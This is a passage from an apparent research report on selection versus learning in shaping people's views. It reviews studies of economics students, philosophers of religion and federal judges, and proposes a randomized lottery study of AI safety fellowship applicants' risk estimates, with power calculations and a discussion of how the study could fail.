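A more recent study combined the two-survey design from Cornell with games like those in the earlier experiments. Girardi and three colleagues surveyed students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst at the beginning and end of a semester (Girardi 2024, *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*). Most were taking one of four courses in intermediate microeconomics, the part of an economics degree that relies most heavily on models of self-interested people. The rest were taking a large nutrition course. Of the 295 students enrolled, 207 completed both surveys.

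The students played games that measured how much money they would share with or return to another person, and earned more if they guessed correctly what others would do. They also gave their opinions on regulation, markets, trust in government and immigration. The design separates selection from the effect of the course with the following equation, from the slides that Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2019) presented:

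*answer = personal level + c × second survey + b × (economics student and second survey)*

The personal level accounts for everything about a student that stays the same over the semester, including whatever led them to choose economics. *c* is the change among nutrition students, and *b* is the additional change among economics students. This is the difference-in-differences method again, so it assumes parallel trends.

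Economics students began the semester with a much more favourable opinion of markets than the comparison group, and were slightly further to the right and slightly less generous. Over the semester, the two groups changed by similar amounts on nearly every measure. The slides report the same result for a conventional course and for one with an unconventional curriculum, which counts against the idea that the standard textbook model is harmful.

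One possible exception was that economics students became less opposed to a statement that the country should prohibit immigration except by people who would improve life for its current residents. In the preliminary sample of 202 students, they moved 0.33 standard deviations relative to the nutrition students, with a standard error of 0.13. This would be fairly strong evidence if it were the only outcome tested, but the study tested many, which made it more likely that at least one would move by chance. After an adjustment for this, a shift this large would occur about 9% of the time if the course had no effect.

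If the other outcomes were about as noisy, the same standard error implies that the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of roughly 0.36 standard deviations. The study could easily have missed a smaller effect, and small effects could add up over the many courses in a degree. Students of intermediate microeconomics have normally taken an introductory course already, so their large initial enthusiasm for markets may come partly from what they learned there. The first decision in the Zurich study, which students made before the first lecture, is a cleaner baseline.

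Much briefer lessons have produced larger changes. Frey and Meier cite an experiment in which a 10- to 12-minute introduction to an economic model of voting reduced students' turnout in a Canadian federal election by 7 percentage points. The Stand-Up Economist review describes another experiment, in which a short statement about the social benefits of self-interest led people to judge greed more favourably, even if they had never studied economics. Girardi and colleagues suggest that such effects may be temporary. People tested minutes or days after a lesson may still have the idea fresh in their minds, while the Amherst survey came months later, after students had had time to return to their usual opinions.

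The nutrition course is the part of this design that the before-and-after survey at Harvard lacked.

### Philosophers who began as believers

Philosophers of religion are far more likely to be theists than other philosophers (see the first section). De Cruz lists later surveys with similar results. In one, 73.1% of 271 philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 23.9% of other philosophers. In another, the figures were 60.5% and 15%. Among the 139 philosophers of religion who described their histories to De Cruz, 61.1% were theists.

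As the first section noted, slightly more of the 139 had lost their faith (17) than found it (13). The members of a specialty full of believers had therefore moved, on balance, slightly away from belief. This can happen whenever a field recruits mostly from one side, because many more people are then in a position to leave that side than to join it.

De Cruz's figures allow a rough check. At the time of the survey, 85 respondents were theists, 11 of whom had once been atheists or agnostics. Another 33 were atheists or agnostics, 12 of whom had once been believers. Assuming that nobody switched more than once, these 118 people started out as follows:

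| Original position | People | Later changed sides | Share who changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believers | 86 | 12 | 14% |
| Nonbelievers | 32 | 11 | 34% |

Nonbelievers were more than twice as likely as believers to change their position, yet slightly more people lost their faith than gained it. De Cruz instead emphasizes that former believers make up over a third of the current atheists and agnostics, while former nonbelievers make up only 13% of the current theists. These figures describe what each group's current members used to believe, so they don't show that studying the philosophy of religion undermines faith more effectively than it creates it.

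The switches also nearly cancel out. Of the 118 respondents, 73% began as believers and 72% are believers now. At the rates in the table, the share of believers would settle at 71%, so there is little reason to expect it to change much more. Nearly all of the specialty's difference from the rest of philosophy would then come from who chose it, if the respondents remember their histories correctly.

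However, "began" can refer to a time before they entered the specialty. Many of those who lost their faith did so as undergraduates, when they first met philosophical objections to it. One woman had gradually been losing her faith when an introductory course ended it. She thinks she has been trying to understand what happened to her ever since, and she became a professor in the field. Her loss of faith was part of the reason she entered the field, so working there can't have caused it.

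The survey also has no comparison group of philosophers outside the specialty. Counting conversions inside a field cannot show the direction of the field's influence without a similar count outside it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 35% of other philosophers began as believers and 20% are believers now. They would have moved 15 points away from belief, while the philosophers of religion moved 1 point. The field effect would then be 14 points *towards* belief, even though more specialists had lost their faith than found it. Working in the specialty might have helped its members keep their faith, or people whose faith was secure might have been more likely to choose it.

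Most changes were not conversions. Twenty-two respondents had become less dogmatic without changing their position, and 23 said their views had become better grounded or more sophisticated. Only 25 reported little or no change. A survey measuring only belief in God at the start and at the end would have missed most of these changes.

De Cruz asked respondents about their earlier beliefs and counted changes in both directions, which makes the survey more informative than a comparison of specialties. Its design is also the easiest of these to copy, since it takes only a questionnaire, but the large surveys of AI authors have not used it.

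### Judges who took an economics course

Economics courses hardly changed economics majors' generosity, but they seem to have had much more effect on judges. From 1976 to 1999, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges taught an intensive economics course to almost half of US federal judges. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) compared judges' rulings before and after they attended, using all published opinions of the federal appeals courts and a million criminal sentences from the trial courts. After the course, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and gave harsher sentences.

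Comparing judges who attended with judges who did not could mislead, because conservative judges might have been keener to study economics. Following each judge over time removes the effect of such lasting differences, as following each student did in Zurich.

A judge might still have applied just when their views were starting to change. The admissions process makes this less likely to matter, because the course was popular with judges of all backgrounds, often had more applicants than places, and admitted them first come, first served. If two judges wanted to attend in 1982 but only one applied in time, and the other had to wait until 1984, their 1983 rulings could be used to compare a judge who had taken the course with one who was just as interested but hadn't taken it yet. An earlier version by Ash and colleagues also reports that the results held up after adjusting for characteristics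 that predicted when judges attended.

Places on the course were given first come, first served rather than at random, so the judges who got in may have been better organized or had friends who told them about it. But these traits are unlikely to make a judge's sentences become harsher in the particular year they attended. Judges also can't easily leave the sample, since they are appointed for life to the federal courts and have to keep deciding cases whether or not they liked the course. Exit selection is therefore a much smaller problem here than it was in Zurich.

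The effects may have lasted for years. In a 2017 version, Ash, Chen and Naidu found that trained judges gave sentences 20%, or ten months, longer than other judges did after *United States v. Booker* gave judges more freedom over sentencing. The Supreme Court decided that case in 2005, at least five years after the courses in the study. The 20% figure compares different judges, though, so it is weaker evidence than changes in the same judge's rulings. In the 2017 version, they also reported more conservative decisions in economic cases and more lenient enforcement of competition law, but neither finding appears in the summary of the 2026 paper.

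A short course changed judges while a semester changed students little, but the studies measured different things. Judges make sentencing decisions every week, and learning that longer sentences might deter crime gives them a new reason to consider. Students who learn about self-interest have no particular reason to become less generous. Ash and colleagues argue that economics persuaded judges because it is a rigorous social science. Testing that would require a comparison with an equally intensive course in another subject.

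AI research lacks both features that make this study persuasive. Programmes that train AI safety researchers often have more applicants than places, but they generally pick the applicants they consider best, so those who get in differ from those who don't. And AI researchers don't produce a steady stream of official decisions that reveal how dangerous they think AI is.

### Colleagues chosen by lot

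The judges also provide a real version of the two offices in the previous section. Panels of three judges usually hear federal appeals, and chance largely determines who sits with whom. A judge who has never taken the course may therefore hear one case with a colleague who has, without having chosen that colleague.

A draft of the paper, quoted in Crooked Timber's *Law and Economics* (2018), reported that sitting on a panel with someone trained in economics affected how a judge decided the next case. There was no effect in a set of placebo cases, where no such influence was expected. The 2017 version found that judges who had sat with trained colleagues also used more economic language in later opinions.

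This design avoids the reflection problem, because the colleague had taken the course before the panel met and the untrained judge could not have caused that. It also avoids the problem of friends who were already alike. But if trained judges influence untrained ones, the comparison group has received some of the course second-hand, and the main estimate probably understates the course's effect.

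Random panels still can't show why the influence occurred. An untrained judge may have heard a convincing argument about deterrence, or may have found it easier to agree with a confident colleague and kept doing so. The draft describes its results as consistent with both peer effects and learning.

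## A study that could answer the question for AI

AI safety fellowships turn away most of the people who apply. If a fellowship chose some of its fellows at random, researchers could compare two groups that had both wanted to enter the field and differed only by chance. The researchers could also survey everyone before the fellowship starts, as the University of Zurich did, and the fellowship could assign colleagues at random, as the American appeals courts do.

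### Who takes part

MATS, which pairs newcomers with established safety researchers for about three months, could supply much of the sample. *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (MATS, 2026) reports that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 804 reached the final stage. Mentors ranked 189 of those 804. MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7% of all applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list. The sample could grow quickly because the programme moved to three cohorts a year in 2026 (MATS, 2026).

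ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches machine learning skills for safety work, is about as selective. It received 571 applications for its May 2026 intake and made about 30 offers. Pivotal (2026), a nine-week fellowship in the same city, takes about 25 people at a time.

New doctoral students in machine learning would form a second group, because many AI researchers never apply to a safety fellowship. Professors would be unlikely to admit students by lottery, so the study team would compare these students with new doctoral students in physics and statistics at the same universities. The team would question all of them after they accept a place but before they arrive. This comparison is weaker than a lottery because it assumes that the groups' views would otherwise have changed in parallel. But it could show whether ordinary AI research makes people calmer while safety research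 makes them more worried.

Some people could end up in either group. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) is by an applicant who was about to start a master's degree in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and gave up the place when MATS made an offer. If MATS had refused, this applicant would have studied among AI researchers anyway, so refused applicants can't stand in for people outside the field. The study also needs a sample of students who applied to neither kind of programme, questioned on the same dates, to measure the gap before entry and the change in opinion among outsiders.

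### Questions before the decision

The team should send the first survey after people apply and before they hear the result. A university should hold the answers, and the invitation should promise that nobody who chooses fellows will ever see them.

Applicants have good reason to want that promise. On the summer 2026 form, they ranked AI risks, and MATS scored each ranking by how closely it matched a reference order. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026) reports that mentors later listed 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth of scores, but only 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. Opinions may not have caused this difference, since people who know the field well may both score higher and be better researchers. Most of the difference also arose before mentors saw the applications. Still, an applicant who disagreed with the reference order had good reason to hide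 it.

Besides their estimates, applicants would report when they first heard the arguments for AI risk, what they had read and whom they knew in the field. They could also estimate an unrelated danger, such as supervolcanoes, before and after reading a one-page argument about it. People whose estimates rise sharply may tend to accept abstract arguments for alarming conclusions, a trait that researchers could otherwise mistake for the influence of friends.

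### A lottery among near-equals

Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, doubts that randomizing admission to a whole cohort would be worthwhile. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and Kidd worries that even slightly worse choices could do harm if AGI is only a few years away. The results would also take 6 to 18 months.

A partial lottery would meet much of this objection. Each mentor would directly admit the applicants they insisted on having, and a lottery would fill the remaining places from other applicants the mentor had already judged acceptable. Everyone would learn the rules before applying. However, the results would describe only borderline applicants, and the strongest applicants may respond to the field differently.

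Programmes are not very good at ranking applicants near the cutoff anyway. MATS (2026) found that applications explained 8% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in a third. Only accepted applicants were rated, so these figures don't show that applications are useless for telling strong candidates from weak ones. But a lottery is fair as long as the applicants in it are nearly equal, and *Advice for applying*, from the mentorship programme SPAR, also says that the difference between accepted and rejected applicants can be small. The applicant who gave up Carnegie Mellon was rejected by two other fellowships and by eight of the nine MATS research groups on the application, and accepted by the ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team.

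If a programme refuses to hold a lottery, the team can compare applicants just above an admission cut-off with those just below it. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It works because a person who scores 71 is much like a person who scores 69, even if only one of them gets in.

The cut-off has to make a big difference to who gets in, however, and the obvious one at MATS does not. In summer 2026, MATS scored applicants to its empirical track, for experimental research, and roughly the top 600 went on to the final stage. MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* (2026) divides 575 of them into tenths by score. In the lowest two tenths, 15 of 117 people (about 13%) received offers. Scoring just above the cut-off therefore raised a person's chance of admission by at most 13 percentage points. Estimating the effect of admission from such a small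 difference would take about 60 times as many people as a lottery in which every winner gets in and every loser stays out.

A higher score cut-off would not help much. MATS suggests rejecting everyone below about the 30th or 40th percentile, on the grounds that people with low scores almost never succeed. But 30% of people in the third decile received offers, compared with fewer than 2% in the fourth and 28% in the fifth. A better dividing line is the one on each mentor's list between the last person who received an offer and the first person on the waiting list. One list is too short to prove anything, so the team would have to combine many.

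### Mentors and housemates

The admission lottery would show whether joining the field changes people's views, but not whether the change comes from the evidence or from the people around them. A second lottery among those admitted would make MATS a larger version of the two-office test.

One MATS group, the "megastream", already has a suitable point for random assignment. Several dozen researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere run it together, and they pitch projects to the fellows at the start. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, fellows then try out projects for about a week and submit their preferences, and the organizers assign them to projects from the second week. The team could ask fellows and mentors to mark every match they would be happy with, and choose among those matches at random. Mentors would have to report their own views before the fellows could influence them.

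Randomly assigned mentors differ in more than their opinions, because a mentor who studies deceptive models also gives fellows different evidence. It would therefore be useful to assign housemates at random too. MATS (2026) describes fellows sharing an office, meals and accommodation, and randomizing housemates would interfere less with their research than randomizing mentors. Housemates also exchange arguments, but they don't decide which experiments a fellow runs.

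If each fellow has one housemate and moves a fifth of the way towards the housemate's earlier estimate, a study of about 100 fellows would have an 80% chance of detecting this influence. It would need to recruit 143 if 30% drop out. Mentors' influence would be harder to detect because their opinions probably vary less. If they varied half as much, detecting the same influence would take four times as many fellows.

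### Five years of answers

The team would repeat the survey 6, 12, 36 and 60 months after the lottery. About three-quarters of MATS fellows continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months, so many would still be on the programme at the 6-month survey. By 36 months most would have ordinary jobs, in the field or outside it, and by 60 months some who had entered the field would have left it.

Leavers are the hardest to find, so at the start everyone should give a personal email address and the names of two people who will know how to reach them. The team should pay refused applicants as much as fellows and try just as hard to reach them, since fellows will probably be easier to trace and more willing to help. If some people still can't be found, the team can calculate how much their missing answers could change the result.

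Each survey would measure four things:

- *Extinction-level risk*, analysed in log-odds. An answer of 0% has no log-odds, so the team must decide in advance what to do with it. If 0% counts as 0.1%, a person who moves from 0% to 1% has changed by 2.3. If it counts as 0.01%, the same person has changed by 4.6, and a few such people could dominate the average.
- *Timelines*, as the year by which the person sees a 50% chance of AGI under a fixed definition. The analysis would compare proportional changes in the expected wait.
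- *Short-term forecasts*, perhaps twenty questions about AI and other subjects that events will settle before the next survey. The penalty for each is the squared distance from the outcome. If something happens, a person who gave it 80% gets a penalty of 0.04, and one who gave it 30% gets 0.49.
- *Deference*, as the names of up to three people whose estimates the person relies on, and how much weight each gets.

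Comparing winners with losers on four outcomes at four dates gives 16 chances to find a difference by accident. If the tests were independent, there would be a 56% chance of at least one crossing the usual 5% threshold even if the field had no effect. The team should therefore name its main result before the lottery. Extinction-level risk at 36 months is a sensible choice, because by then the excitement of the programme should have worn off and most people should still be traceable.

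### How many people

A field effect of 0.3 standard deviations would be worth detecting. Among the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, the middle half of the risk estimates ran from 14% to 50%, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.35 in log-odds. If applicants' answers vary as much, an effect of 0.3 standard deviations would raise someone's risk estimate from 20% to 27%.

The sample for an 80% chance of detecting that effect follows in three steps:

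- *A single survey after the lottery:* 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 174 people in each group. The 1.96 comes from allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of success.
- *With a baseline:* if people's first answers have a correlation of 0.7 with their later ones, the first answers explain 0.7², or 49%, of the variation. The team then needs only 51% as many people, about 89 in each group.
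- *With drop-out:* if 30% stop answering, the team must start with 89 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 127 in each group.

The correlation of 0.7 is a guess, and over five years it could easily be lower. If it were 0.5, each group would need 187 people. The allowance for drop-out covers the loss of precision but not the bias that would result if, for example, the refused applicants who had stopped worrying were the ones who stopped answering.

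MATS could reach 127 people in each group within a year. In summer 2026 it could have held a lottery for 63 places among the 63 people on its waiting list and the 63 lowest-ranked people who received offers, which would have produced 63 winners and 63 losers. Two cohorts of that size would bring each group to 126, and a third would provide a margin.

These numbers are for the effect of winning a place, which is smaller than the effect of entering the field because many losers will enter anyway and some winners won't. MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field, so 80% is an optimistic but reasonable figure for winners. Nobody seems to have published a figure for refused applicants. If 80% of winners and 40% of losers enter, winning a place raises the chance of entry by 40 percentage points. If entering the field has an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, the difference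 between winners and losers would then be 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 standard deviations. The sample would have to be about six times as large (1 ÷ 0.4²) to detect it.

| Refused applicants who enter anyway (80% of winners enter) | Difference in entry rate (points) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 353 |
| 40% | 40 | 794 |
| 60% | 20 | 3,177 |

At 63 winners per cohort, MATS would need more than four years to reach 794 and about 17 years to reach 3,177, so several programmes would have to pool their lotteries.

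Dividing the difference in views between winners and losers by the difference in their entry rates also assumes that a place changes people's views only by getting them into the field. This is doubtful, because three months among safety researchers could change the views of a fellow who then goes into finance. The team should first publish the simple comparison between winners and losers, which doesn't need this assumption. The result of the division would also describe only the people whose entry depended on winning, who are unlikely to include the most committed applicants.

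### What each explanation predicts

| Measurement | Selection | Learning | Socialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants and non-applicants before any decision | Almost as far apart as the field and outsiders are today | Much closer together | Much closer together |
| Lottery winners and losers at 36 months | Same average | Different averages | Different averages |
| A housemate's earlier estimate | No effect | No effect if both see the same evidence | Fellows move towards it |
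| Short-term forecasts | Winners no more accurate than losers | Winners more accurate | Winners share their colleagues' mistakes |
| Secret evidence becomes public | Still no gap between winners and losers | Losers catch up | Gap remains |
| People who leave the field | Keep the view they applied with | Keep the view they acquired | Drift back towards their first answer |
| A trusted forecaster changes a date without giving reasons | No response | Little response | Followers change theirs too |

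All three processes probably operate at once, so their sizes matter more than which column fits best. In the invented example from the start of this report, entrants began at 18%, members now average 30%, and the field effect was 5 points. If entrants moved a fifth of the way towards their colleagues, their colleagues' influence would account for 2.4 points of that 12-point gap, about half of the field effect. Some of the 2.4 points could still be learning, because housemates give each other arguments as well as set an example.

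The surveys can also measure exit selection by showing whether people who leave between 12 and 36 months were already less worried at 12 months than those who stay.

### How the study could fail

*Refused applicants may read the same material.* Much of it is free, and SPAR advises technical applicants to work through ARENA's curriculum to strengthen their applications. If losers learn as much at home as winners learn in Berkeley, the lottery will show no difference between the groups, which could be mistaken for evidence that nobody learned anything. The surveys should therefore ask what people have read. Losers can also apply again, and with three cohorts a year some will be fellows within months. The analysis must still count them as losers, because if the most persistent people moved to the other group, the groups would no longer be random.

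*Refusal may change people too.* People who have just been rejected by a field may find it comforting to decide that its problem was never very serious. Winners would then look more worried than losers even if the fellowship had no effect on them. To check for this, the team should send a few questions within days of the decision, before the fellowship starts, and see whether the gap already appears. Comparing losers with applicants who never came close to a place wouldn't help, because those applicants were refused too.

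A major AI event, such as a disaster or a system that can do most jobs, could push lottery winners and losers up together. Comparing them would still be valid, but it would measure the field's effect after a shock, which may be smaller than in quiet times. Spreading the lottery over several cohorts helps, because the same event would come before some people entered the field and two years after others did.

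*Repeated surveys may change the answers.* People who expect a question again may think about it more, or try to be consistent. The team could leave a random fifth of each group out of the surveys at 6 and 12 months, then compare their answers at 36 months with everyone else's. People can also come to use a scale differently. At the end of its 2026 course, ARENA asked participants how accurately they had rated their own skills five weeks earlier. Most thought they had been about right, but a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves. Probabilities are less vague than ratings out of ten, though people may still learn how their colleagues regard a number like 10%.

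The most serious danger for a study of fellowships is that applicants may already be convinced. ARENA advertises mainly where people already know something about AI safety, and it selects partly for how likely they are to pursue it. Eight of its 26 participants in 2026 came from safety work or another fellowship, and six had a job in the field confirmed before the course began. If such people already share the field's estimates when they apply, a fellowship can change little, and any earlier effect of books, courses and friends will look like entry selection.

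There is some disagreement about how convinced applicants already are. A critic commenting on *AI safety undervalues founders* claimed that half the people finishing MATS could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. That is one person's impression, but the baseline survey could test it by asking applicants to state the argument in a few sentences. If most applicants are already convinced, the team should run the same lottery for an introductory course that has more applicants than places. Those students would be much earlier in the process, but far fewer of them will ever work in AI safety, so the sample would have to be much larger.

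### A cheaper version

A programme could start with the applications it already has. MATS holds records from five cohorts, including mentors' evaluations of fellows. For each mentor's list, the team would pair the last person to receive an offer with the first who did not, then contact both and ask for their current estimates. The team would need new permission to use the applications for research, because people submitted them to win a place. It should ignore the existing alumni survey, which covers only people who chose to answer and over-represents those who did well.

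The summer 2026 records contain a measure of belief from before the decision, since nearly every applicant has a score for ranking AI risks. It is a poor substitute for a private baseline because applicants wrote the rankings for the selectors, and because people can agree about which risks come first but disagree about how likely they are. Two people who had not seen the results could also rate the concern expressed in old application essays, but applicants wrote those for the selectors too.

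With 63 people in each group, 30% drop-out and a correlation of 0.3 between the old measure and present opinion, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.57 standard deviations. That is a rise from 20% to 35%, so the study could easily miss an ordinary field effect. But researchers could use public career records to find out within weeks how many rejected applicants had entered the field anyway. They need that figure to work out whether the full study will take 353 people in each group or 3,177.
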